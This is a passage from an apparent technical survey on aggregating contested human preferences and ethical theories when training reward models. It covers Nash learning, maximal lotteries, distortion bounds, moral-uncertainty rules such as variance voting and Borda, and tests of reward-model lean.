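A player who always answers C never does worse than a tie, so both players end up answering C. In the cycle of A, B and C, every fixed answer loses to another. For example, a player who always answers A loses by 33 points to one who always answers C. A player who gives each answer a third of the time has an expected margin of zero against every opponent. Any other mix loses to some opponent. If it gives B more often than C, for example, an opponent can beat it by always answering A.

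The two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so neither can guarantee more than a tie. The best strategy therefore at least ties on average with every opponent. This is also the definition of a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the best strategy and the maximal lottery coincide exactly for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty on drift. With open-ended text, developers approximate the solution by having the language model play against versions of itself.

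Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Nash learning therefore protects minority positions only when majority preferences form a cycle. In the original example, the solution is always C, even though 75 annotators put L or N first. The penalty on drift from the starting model makes this less extreme. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model answers C 84 percent of the time, L 12 percent and N 3 percent.

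When the solution mixes responses, the weights don't measure support. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 16 libertarians move C to last place, creating such a cycle, the lottery gives C 58 percent, N 38 percent and L 4 percent, although L is still the first choice of 40 annotators.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object to the game itself. They argue that preparing for the worst possible opponent makes Nash learning pessimistic, which may not suit a chatbot. They propose starting from one response and repeatedly moving to another, with moves to preferred responses more likely. The trained model produces each response as often as this process visits it in the long run. If the odds of each move follow the odds in the pairwise results, the free-will example gives C 45 percent,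 L 33 percent and N 22 percent. Standard training with β at 1 gives nearly the same figures (45, 34 and 21 percent). Koriyama and Liang prove that all three methods roughly agree when the preferences are close to ones a single reward can represent, so the choice between them matters most when there are strong cycles.

### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Suppose the developer wants to maximise users' average satisfaction. Comparisons don't record how strongly anyone prefers one response to another, so every rule risks choosing badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this risk with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve divided by the average that the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average satisfaction that was possible.

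In this setting, each annotator values every response somewhere between 0 and 1. Annotators choose between two responses with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their values multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably annotators pick the response they value more. When k is 5, an annotator who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

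For a maximal lottery, the worst possible distortion is (k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k). For Borda, and so for standard training without a penalty on drift, Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at most the square of that number:

| k | Maximal lottery, worst case | Borda, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for Borda lies between the two columns. For large k, it is at least about k, or twice the figure for the maximal lottery.

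With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee less distortion than the maximal lottery. The proof uses a population where the labels don't reveal which response is best. For example, suppose a fifth of annotators value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response has an average value of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. Yet every pair splits 50 to 50, because the few who strongly prefer the special response choose it almost every time, while the many who slightly prefer the others often choose it by chance. A rule that sees only these labels can therefore pick the special response only by luck.

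The maximal lottery achieves the limit because it wins at least half of its comparisons against every alternative, including the most satisfying one. If it were much less satisfying than that alternative, it would lose more than half of their comparisons.

Standard training does far worse once developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which almost all comparisons involve one popular response that the starting model hardly ever produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the two responses that the chatbot can realistically choose between. The distortion then grows exponentially with k, while the limit for Nash learning stays the same. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons between responses that the starting model often produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the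 distortion can get when the comparisons match the starting model exactly.

These are worst cases, so a developer can't use them to estimate the loss on an ordinary dataset. They also measure only satisfaction, so they guarantee nothing for a developer who wants the reward to represent expert judgment or each camp's share of the population.

### Answers in proportion to support

Voting theorists call proportional sampling "random dictatorship" because one randomly drawn person decides each time. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite, since their ballot matters only when they are drawn. But the method requires each person's first choice, which pairwise totals don't show.

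*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers the nearest substitute for developers who have only pairwise totals. A response can't be the first choice of more annotators than vote for it in its worst comparison, because everyone who ranks it first also votes for it there. This limits first choices to 60 for C, 40 for L and 35 for N. The method makes each response's probability proportional to its limit. The limits add up to 135, so C gets 44 percent, L 30 percent and N 26 percent.

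This overstates C, which has only 25 first choices. But the method gives every response at least 1/1.35, or 74 percent, of its true share, whatever rankings produced the totals. If there are only two responses, or three in the cycle of A, B and C, the ceilings add up to 100 and the shares are exact.

The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under Borda's rule, 25 of the 40 libertarians could make L win by voting tactically against C. Under this method, if all 40 rank C last, C's ceiling falls to 25 percent and L's share rises from 30 to 40 percent. They can't push it higher, because L's ceiling is its true share of first choices.

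Proportional rules give majorities less weight. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that no rule can always pick the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every position some fixed part of its share. Its method has a setting that lets developers trade one goal off against the other. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training beat a random choice of film in 78 percent of comparisons and Nash learning did so in 77 percent, but both left at least one group of fans with nothing. The most proportional setting won 60 percent of comparisons but gave every film at least 49 percent of its fans' share.

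Results with language models were less clear. When a small model answered questions about favourite colours, the most proportional setting beat the original model 62 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for DPO, and still gave at least one colour only 9 percent of its proper share. On general prompts with simulated groups of users, the method was fairer than DPO for style preferences, giving the worst-served group 50 percent of its proper share compared with 38 percent under DPO. For expertise preferences, the two hardly differed (14 and 13 percent). GPT-4.1 judged which group each response suited, which added noise.

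### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer may worry less about shares than about leaving one group with answers it can't stand. The maximin rule chooses the distribution that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Minimax regret minimises the largest loss any group suffers compared with getting its favourite answer.

Both rules need to know how much each group values each response. Suppose that every group values its first choice at 1 and its last choice at 0. The results depend heavily on the value of the second choice:

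| Value that groups give the responses | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice worth 0.6 | C every time | C every time |
| Second choice worth 0.2 | One third each | One third each |
| Second choice worth 0.6, but supporters of N value every response half as much | C 63%, N 38% | C 71%, L 29% |

In the first row, C is a compromise that every group can accept. In the second row, no group much likes its second choice, so the fairest solution is to take turns. The rules differ in the third row, where supporters of N are hard to please. Maximin gives them extra answers because they are the least satisfied. Minimax regret gives them none because they lose less than the others when they don't get their favourite.

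Neither rule depends on group size. The 25 compatibilists count as much as the 40 libertarians, and so would a group of three people who all held an eccentric view. The developer therefore has to decide which groups count. Under maximin, a group also gains influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. One comparison per annotator isn't enough data, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that methods for protecting groups generally require knowing who belongs to which group.

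Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a goal close to minimax regret. They use the ratio, rather than the difference, between what each group gets and what it would get from the single distribution that suits it best. Their method can give different groups different answers, and groups can overlap. It guarantees every named group the same limit on distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population. The amount of data it needs rises slowly with the number of groups but steeply as the smallest group shrinks.

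The first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. People were grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random, and 1.08 under the new method. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random choice did. In a second test, a language model played 16 kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.07 under the new method. Random choice did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

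Giving each group the answer it prefers does no harm when the groups are choosing coffee. But if a chatbot gives libertarians L and compatibilists C, both groups may be highly satisfied and neither will learn why the other disagrees. Halpern and colleagues mention the same danger with personalised models, which can reinforce what users already think. The approach works better when groups want different levels of detail in an account of free will than when they want different conclusions.

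### Should a chatbot answer at random?

Proportional sampling, and a maximal lottery when there is a cycle, both produce a chatbot that may argue for a different position each time someone asks. One advantage is that this avoids pushing millions of users in the same direction, as a chatbot that always defended compatibilism would. Halpern and colleagues note that, over repeated use, random sampling preserves the population's diversity and counteracts trained models' tendency to repeat a few high-scoring responses. They think this is particularly valuable in creative work. Each reader also gets a full argument for one position, which a response surveying all the positions would not have room for. If a user asks for a persuasive essay on free will and doesn't say which side to take, drawing a position at random seems reasonable.

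The case against random advocacy is that people use chatbots individually. A user who asks about free will on Monday may read that it is an illusion, and on Tuesday that it is real and incompatible with determinism. The user can't tell from either essay that the position was chosen at random. Most users ask only once and will take the essay as the chatbot's considered answer. A label such as "one of three main positions" would help, but a label that explained the other two would be a short survey. Random advocacy also conflicts with the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which call for balance by default.

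The developer could instead use the lottery to set the emphasis within one answer, so that a survey gives 40 percent of its space to L, 35 percent to N and 25 percent to C. This makes some sense for proportional shares, although space would then reflect popularity among annotators rather than the strength of the arguments. It makes little sense for a maximal lottery, whose weights are good for avoiding defeat in comparisons, a different aim from explaining a debate. Among the original annotators, the lottery would give compatibilism all the space. After 16 libertarians changed their minds about second place, it would give libertarianism 4 percent.

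The guarantees don't apply to a blended answer either, because they cover only responses that annotators have compared. A survey with a 40, 35 and 25 percent split is a new response, which annotators may like or dislike for its own qualities. The developer should therefore write surveys with different emphases and let annotators compare them with each other and with the essays. If every annotator ranks the survey S second, as before, the maximal lottery chooses S every time.

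That result is fragile, however. If 11 of the 100 annotators, all supporters of N, move S to last place, as in the earlier example, the maximal lottery becomes 56 percent L, 40 percent S and 4 percent C. The chatbot would go from always surveying the debate to arguing for libertarianism more than half the time. A developer who wants surveys by default should probably put that in a written policy and use the annotators' votes to choose among surveys.

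Random ordering is still useful when a chatbot surveys several positions, because readers may give more weight to the first one. Over many conversations, it would spread that advantage evenly among the positions.

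## Combining ethical theories that have no common scale

A developer who is unsure which ethical theory is right can use a voting rule to decide which answer to a moral question should get the highest reward. The rule combines the theories as it would combine people's preferences, with each theory weighted by the developer's credence in it.

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse whether his estranged son has forgiven him. The son hasn't, and the nurse asks a chatbot what to do. Three possible responses advise the nurse to lie, to stay silent, or to tell the truth. The developer takes three theories seriously: utilitarianism, which judges acts by the wellbeing they produce; a deontological theory with a strict duty not to deceive; and virtue ethics, on which the nurse should act as an honest and kind person would. Each theory has its own scale, and the numbers are invented:

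| Theory | Credence | Lie | Stay silent | Tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.35 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

### Adding up the scores

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use the word choiceworthiness for what these scores measure, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and adding up the results:

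expected choiceworthiness of a = sum over theories i of credence(i) × score of a on theory i

Lying gets 40 + 0 + 0 = 40, silence gets 24 + 0.28 + 0.25 = 24.53, and the truth gets 0 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. Lying wins only because the utilitarian scores happen to run up to 100. Dividing them by 100 changes nothing within utilitarianism, but the totals become 0.40 for lying, 0.77 for silence and 0.50 for the truth, so silence wins.

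The rule copies the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts, and its main attraction is that it accounts for stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of an act that slightly benefits a human but massively harms some animals. Someone with 49 percent credence that those animals matter morally would be reckless to ignore them just because the other view is slightly more likely.

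Comparing stakes across theories, however, requires scores with a common unit. Gambles can fix the relative sizes of scores within a theory. A utilitarian score of 60 for silence means silence is as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the lie and a 40 percent chance of the truth. But multiplying every utilitarian score by the same positive number doesn't change which options and gambles are equally good, so gambles can't determine how many deontological points a utilitarian point is worth.

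MacAskill and colleagues show that agreement between two theories on some cases doesn't settle the exchange rate between them. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but they agree with utilitarians that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the drug is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. For someone aged 64, it is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but about 0.54 on prioritarianism. One prioritarian point therefore equals 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 17 in the second.

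If deontology and virtue ethics share a scale from 0 to 1, lying scores highest overall whenever the gap between utilitarianism's best and worst options counts for more than about 3.3 times the same gap on either of the other two theories. A developer who adds up raw scores sets an exchange rate between the theories, even if unintentionally.

### Giving each theory an equal say

When ethical theories have no common scale, a developer can rescale them so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Scaling all three theories from 0 to 1 in this way gives the totals of 0.40, 0.77 and 0.50 above.

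MacAskill and colleagues object that giving every theory an equal range favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. They imagine someone with 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Lying would save her family from a murderer. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives are under utilitarianism, so the absolutist theory determines what she should do, despite her 1 percent credence in it.

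They prefer variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose one theory scores half of 100 options at 0 and the other half at 1. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.5. A second theory that scores 98 options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.07. After rescaling, the gap between the best and worst options is about seven times as large on the second theory as on the first, which stops the first theory from dominating ordinary choices.

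There is also a geometric argument for using variance. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice. If we treat each theory's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per option, their standard deviation is proportional to the distance from that point to the nearest point where all scores are equal. Theories with the same variance are therefore the same distance from having no influence.

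In the nurse's case, the utilitarian scores have a mean of 53.3 and a standard deviation of 41.1, so lying becomes (100 − 53.3) / 41.1 = 1.14. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Theory | Lie | Stay silent | Tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Deontology | −1.39 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Virtue ethics | −1.30 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Total, weighted by credence | −0.36 | 0.51 | −0.15 |

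Silence wins again, with the truth second and lying last, the same order as with equal ranges.

### Theories that only rank

Some theories may not supply scores. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. Expected choiceworthiness and variance voting both depend on the relative sizes of such gaps.

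MacAskill proposes treating such theories as voters with ranked ballots and weighting their Borda scores by credence. An option's Borda score under a theory is the number of options it beats. Lying beats two options under utilitarianism and none under the other theories, so it gets 0.40 × 2 = 0.80. Silence scores highest, with 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, and telling the truth gets 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 = 0.95.

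Following the most credible theory would mean lying. So would choosing the option most likely to be best, since the probability of being best is 0.40 for lying, 0.35 for telling the truth and 0.25 for staying silent. MacAskill and colleagues think both rules ignore useful information in cases like this. The developer is certain that silence is at least second best, which seems to matter more than lying's small lead in the probability of being best.

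They also reject rules that always pick the Condorcet winner, because under any such rule, raising the credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's standards. In one example with five theories, raising the credence in one of them from 1/16 to 1/4 changes the winner from D to B, although that theory ranks D above B. Borda's rule never makes the result worse in this way.

One objection is that Borda's rule treats each step in a ranking as equally large, but a purely ordinal theory gives no reason to do so. The rule is also neutral towards risk. If two equally credible theories rank three options in opposite orders, with silence second in both, all three tie, even though a cautious person might choose silence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who accepts neutrality towards risk when theories supply scores should also accept it when they supply only rankings.

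### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under proportional chances voting, the method Newberry and Ord prefer, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

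In the nurse's case there are 40 utilitarian delegates, 35 deontologists and 25 virtue ethicists. If they all vote for their favourites, lying has a 40 percent chance, the truth 35 percent and silence 25 percent. Putting each theory's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, the delegates can compare this lottery with a deal to choose silence:

| Delegates | Value of the lottery | Value of silence for certain |
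|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Deontological | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Virtue-ethical | 0.46 | 1.00 |

All three groups prefer the deal, and no step requires comparing a utilitarian point with a deontological one. But the deal has to be binding, because if everyone else votes for silence, the utilitarians can raise their expected value from 0.60 to 0.76 by voting for the lie.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that is wrong according to almost every theory. If an AI system drew a theory at random 1,000 times, a theory with a credence of 0.1 percent would have a 63 percent chance of being drawn at least once. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a method that no actual parliament could use. The imaginary delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the developer then picks the option with the most votes.

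Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose each of two theories gives its preferred option 100 and the other theory's preferred option 0, and both give a third option 45. No choice of credences and exchange rate makes the third option best, because at least one of the first two options always has a weighted average of 50 or more. But proportional chances voting may not select the third option either. With 50 delegates on each side, a lottery between the first two options is worth 50 to both sides, so delegates who care only about expected value would refuse a compromise worth 45 but accept one worth 55.

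The parliament also has no settled rules. Delegates who decide one question at a time can produce the same cycles as human majorities, and they can't give way on a minor question in return for a major one later. A parliament that settled all of a chatbot's future answers together would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out its decisions.

### When the list of options changes the answer

Suppose the developer adds a fourth response, which advises the nurse to sedate the man without his consent so that he stops asking. All three theories score it at −10 and rank it last. On the utilitarian scale, that is only slightly below the truth, but the other two theories use much smaller scales. Yet under variance voting the totals become 0.83 for lying, 0.59 for silence and 0.05 for the truth, so lying now wins. The new option increases the spread of the deontological and virtue-ethical scores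 so much that, after normalisation, their differences over the other three responses almost vanish.

Borda's rule passes this test, because each of the original options gains one point. But duplicates can still change its result, as the second libertarian essay did. If the developer replaces the lie with three versions that every theory ranks in the same order, the top-ranked version gets 2.80 points and silence gets 2.45.

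MacAskill and colleagues respond with a measure over the options, which gives each one a weight. If the three lies share the weight of one option, silence wins again. For variance voting, the developer can also set each theory's scale once, across all possible options, so that adding one strange option hardly affects the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are infinitely many possible options and no obviously right way to weight them. A developer can at least use a large, fixed set of prompts and responses, which makes the results consistent, though people can still dispute the choice of set.

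How developers count theories matters less if they avoid the rule of following the most credible theory. If they divide utilitarianism into two versions with credences of 0.20 each, deontology becomes the most credible theory, and anyone using that rule switches from lying to telling the truth. Variance voting and Borda's rule give the same totals as before the split, as long as the two versions agree about the options.

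### Theories with extreme stakes

Expected choiceworthiness has a further problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, even when the theories share a unit. Suppose all three theories are on a scale from 0 to 1, so that silence leads with 0.77, and the developer adds a fourth theory with a credence of 0.001. On this theory, a truthful answer is worth 1,000 and the other two options are worth nothing. This adds a full point to the truthful answer's score, so it wins, although the developer is 99.9 percent sure that the fourth theory is wrong.

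*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem mathematically and proposes two rules that avoid it. They pick the option with either the highest trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme scores, or the highest median. If each score is weighted by the credence in its theory, the medians in the nurse's case are 0 for lying, 0.8 for silence and 0.6 for the truth, with or without the fourth theory.

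Both rules still need a common scale because they compare scores from different theories. They can also leave out stakes that deserve attention. In the example of harm to animals, the median reflects only the 51 percent credence that the act is slightly beneficial, not the 49 percent credence that it is a moral disaster.

Variance voting and the parliament limit fanaticism in different ways. Under variance voting with three options, no rescaled score can exceed 1.41, so a theory with a credence of 0.001 can add at most 0.0014 to any total. In the parliament, a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, however high the stakes.

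Some philosophers think we should accept a degree of fanaticism, which means sometimes giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. For example, one plan might benefit one person picked at random from a million, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. The second plan is the fanatical choice, but it seems better for everyone, because each person has the same chance of benefiting under both plans and would gain more under the second. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent across choices.

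The choice of rule is itself uncertain, and weighing the rules by credence would require another rule. Some philosophers think this regress defeats the project. One reply is that accounting for some uncertainty is better than accounting for none. The regress matters little in the nurse's case, because equal ranges, equal variance, Borda's rule and the parliament all select silence.

### Tests on trolley problems

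*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) turned these ideas into training methods. Its agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. On the utilitarian theory, the score is minus the number of people harmed. On the deontological theory, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

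With equal credences, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley if X is more than 2. If the deontological penalty is −10 instead of −1, which is the same theory in different units, X has to be more than 11. Variance voting gives the same result in both cases.

Their version of variance voting handles a series of decisions. A theory's vote for an action is the action's expected long-run score minus the average for all available actions, divided by a typical spread that the method estimates across many situations. Because the spread isn't recalculated for every choice, a theory has more influence when more is at stake by its own standards.

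They compared this with Nash voting, in which each theory is a player with a fixed budget to use on votes for or against actions. The players learn how to vote by competing with each other, and each player's votes are multiplied by the credence in its theory. When there was only one decision, each player used its whole budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence won whether X was small or large. When each episode contained two trolley problems, players sometimes saved their budget for the more important one.

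Nash voting also failed to compromise in another task, where the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism and the worst under deontology, and diverting was a reasonable compromise. Variance voting diverted the trolley when the credences in the two theories were close, but Nash voting almost never did. It did so occasionally when the players had trained without knowing which opponent they would face.

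Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with scores of −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, while Nash voting was unaffected. The agent never took the action, but under variance voting its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, much as the sedation option changes the advice to the nurse. Averaging the spread across situations didn't help, because the action was available in all of them.

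In a task where the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, agents trained with Q-learning, a common method, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning computed each theory's forecast as if that theory would also control the next step, so utilitarianism voted for the lie and then lost the vote on pushing. The problem disappeared when the forecasts used the action that the combined vote would select. This result matters for chatbots that hold long conversations.

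The experiments show how the rules behave when someone has already written down the scores, but not where a developer could get such scores for open-ended text.

### Five perspectives from one language model

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to estimate how good each available action was from five perspectives: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. They merged the five estimates into one reward and used it to retrain an agent that had already learned its basic task, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

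In one test, a robot had to cross an 8 by 8 grid to fetch milk, comforting five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. The retrained robot handled the babies almost perfectly but didn't always take an ideal path to the milk. A reward the researchers wrote by hand worked better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified waking a baby as wrong but still recommended the step because it led towards the milk.

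The other test was a driving game in which the agent had to avoid other cars, rescue trapped grandmothers and change lanes as little as possible. The handwritten reward produced an agent that rescued many grandmothers but crashed too often. The merged reward balanced the goals better and led to more rescues than feedback from simulated humans, who followed rules set by the researchers.

Dubey and colleagues' method for merging the estimates did better on most of the ethical goals than a majority vote, the highest estimate or a plain average. The method comes from techniques for combining sensor readings and reduces the influence of sources that conflict with the rest. A sensor that disagrees with four others is probably faulty, but an ethical theory that disagrees with four others may be the only one that takes some victim into account. The method also doesn't explicitly include the developer's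 credences. Both games used in the tests had goals that hardly anyone would dispute, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method handles real conflicts between theories.

Developers who find credences hard to justify could rank the theories instead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets the people responsible for a system do this, with ties allowed. In its example, a diabetic who has lost his insulin can wait for a delivery or take his neighbour's. Waiting leads to 0.84 expected deaths and taking the insulin to 0.50. A ranking needs no common unit, but a strict duty not to steal, if ranked first, would rule out taking the insulin however many lives were at stake.

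### What a theory's judge can tell a reward model

To train a reward model for each theory, a developer needs a judge, either a person who knows the theory well or a language model instructed to apply it. If the judge compares pairs of responses, the labels produce a ranking. For the nurse's question, a deontological judge prefers the truth to silence and silence to the lie.

On this theory, silence is nearly as good as the truth and far better than the lie, but the labels don't show this. If the judge always answers the same way, a Bradley–Terry model with the usual penalty on large rewards gives the three responses equally spaced rewards, so the value of silence changes from 0.8 to 0.5. Rescaling the three theories' rewards to equal variance and adding them then ranks the responses in the same order as Borda's rule, so a developer who believes they are using variance voting is actually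 using Borda's rule.

Inconsistent answers do produce unequal gaps, but these gaps measure how reliably the judge tells two options apart, which has little to do with how serious a wrong would be. For example, a judge who prefers the truth to silence 69 percent of the time puts the truth 0.8 ahead. The judge may be inconsistent because it is unsure what the theory implies, or because the difference is hard to spot in the text.

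Asking for scores doesn't automatically put the theories on a common scale. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models rate, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the conduct in 42,501 everyday dilemmas was under each of five theories. They then merged the models' ratings into a probability that the conduct was acceptable under each theory. A broken promise and a murder could both get 0.01 because both are almost certainly wrong, even though murder is much worse.

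Comparisons between gambles would give more information. The developer could ask the deontological judge to choose between silence for certain and a gamble between the truth and the lie, and vary the odds until the judge is indifferent. With the scores above, that happens at an 80 percent chance of the truth. Some judges will reasonably refuse, since a theory like Kant's may have no answer. Borda's rule is then the better choice.

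Even perfect answers to these questions would not settle the exchange rate between theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest inferring it from what people think someone should do when unsure which theory is right. Suppose people accept the three credences and the scores within each theory but still advise silence. Then the utilitarian range is worth at most 3.3 times the others, assuming those two are equal. Many such judgments could narrow the estimate, though people may disagree about the exchange rate as much as they do about the theories.

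### Theories about what is true

Utilitarianism, if true, implies a ranking of the possible advice to the nurse, but libertarianism about free will doesn't imply a ranking of essays. Libertarianism could be true even though the best response to a curious user is a survey of all three positions, so a libertarian delegate in the parliament would have no basis for choosing how to vote.

The developer has to add an assumption about how good each response would be if each position were true. The unsure philosopher described earlier made such an assumption by valuing an essay only if its position was true. The developer sets this scale, and it is the same whichever position is true, so the problem of a common unit doesn't arise. The developer can calculate expected value in the ordinary way, and variance voting would only distort the result.

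Borda's rule is harder to justify here, because it needs a full ranking under each position. If libertarianism is true, the compatibilist essay C is right that we have free will but wrong that free will is compatible with determinism. Essay N, which denies free will, is wrong about the main point but may be right that the two are incompatible. Libertarianism doesn't determine which of these essays should come second.

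Within ethics too, the methods in this section suit questions about what to do, such as whether the nurse should lie. "Is utilitarianism true?" is a question about what to believe, and treating the theories as voters on it gives odd results. On utilitarian grounds, the best answer is the one with the best consequences, which could be an essay arguing that utilitarianism is false. A developer could instead have the chatbot state how likely each position is and reward it for accuracy, but only if there were an agreed way to check the answer.

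## Testing the trained reward model on contested questions

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. Accuracy is hard to interpret on a contested question. No model can predict more than 60 percent of the free-will annotators' choices between C and L, or more than 65 percent of their choices in the other two pairs, so the best possible accuracy is 63 percent. Any rewards that rank C first, L second and N last reach that limit, whatever the size of the gaps between them.

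Four other tests are more informative. The developer should write down the result the chosen target implies before running each test, because the same gap between two positions can be right for one target and wrong for another.

### The swap test

The developer prepares matched sets of three essays, one for each position, with the same length, structure and tone. People who hold each position check that its essay is accurate and well argued. The reward model then scores all the essays as answers to the same prompt, and the developer averages the score gaps between positions.

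If the reward should reflect a panel's pairwise votes, C should lead L by about 0.28 and N by about 0.76, as in the fitted rewards. If company policy is to favour no position, the gaps should be near zero. A handful of essays isn't enough to measure these gaps reliably. If rewards for essays on the same side have a standard deviation of 1, the developer needs about 100 sets of essays to measure a gap to within 0.28 with 95 percent confidence. Writing each essay in a short and a long version also shows whether the model rewards the position or the length.

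The test needs to change when users ask for a particular position. "Make the case for compatibilism" and "Make the case against free will" are different prompts, and rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. The developer can write a good and a flawed essay for each prompt, then compare the margins between their rewards. If the good compatibilist essay beats the flawed one by 1.5, but the good essay against free will beats its flawed version by only 0.2, the reward model barely distinguishes good arguments against free will from flawed ones. A chatbot trained on it may then learn to argue that position weakly.

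A reward model that ignores the essays' arguments can also give them equal rewards. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models on stereotypes. Among the high-ranked models, only the three that avoided stereotypes most strongly didn't prefer a coherent sentence to an irrelevant one. Each set should therefore include an essay on a different subject, which ought to score well below the other three. The paper also warns against comparing raw score gaps between reward models, since each has its own scale.

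### Where a lean comes from

An unexpected gap between positions may come from the annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes any systematic tilt in a learned reward to the feedback. For example, if annotators favour responses that agree with the user, the reward will too. But this analysis assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit it perfectly.

Real reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how ten leading reward models, all based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships,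 such as "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized.

One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model still scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

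One-word answers are very different from essays, and a preference for the word "freedom" isn't a position on free will, though it could raise the scores of essays that affirm free will. A developer can look for the cause of the gap between L and N by training a second reward model on the same labels but from a different base model. If the gap changes a lot, the annotators aren't its only source.

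### The duplicate test

For this test, the developer adds paraphrases of one essay, some of them slightly weaker, and collects comparisons between them and the other essays. After retraining, the reward model should still rank the original three essays in the same order. The developer then repeats the test for the other two positions.

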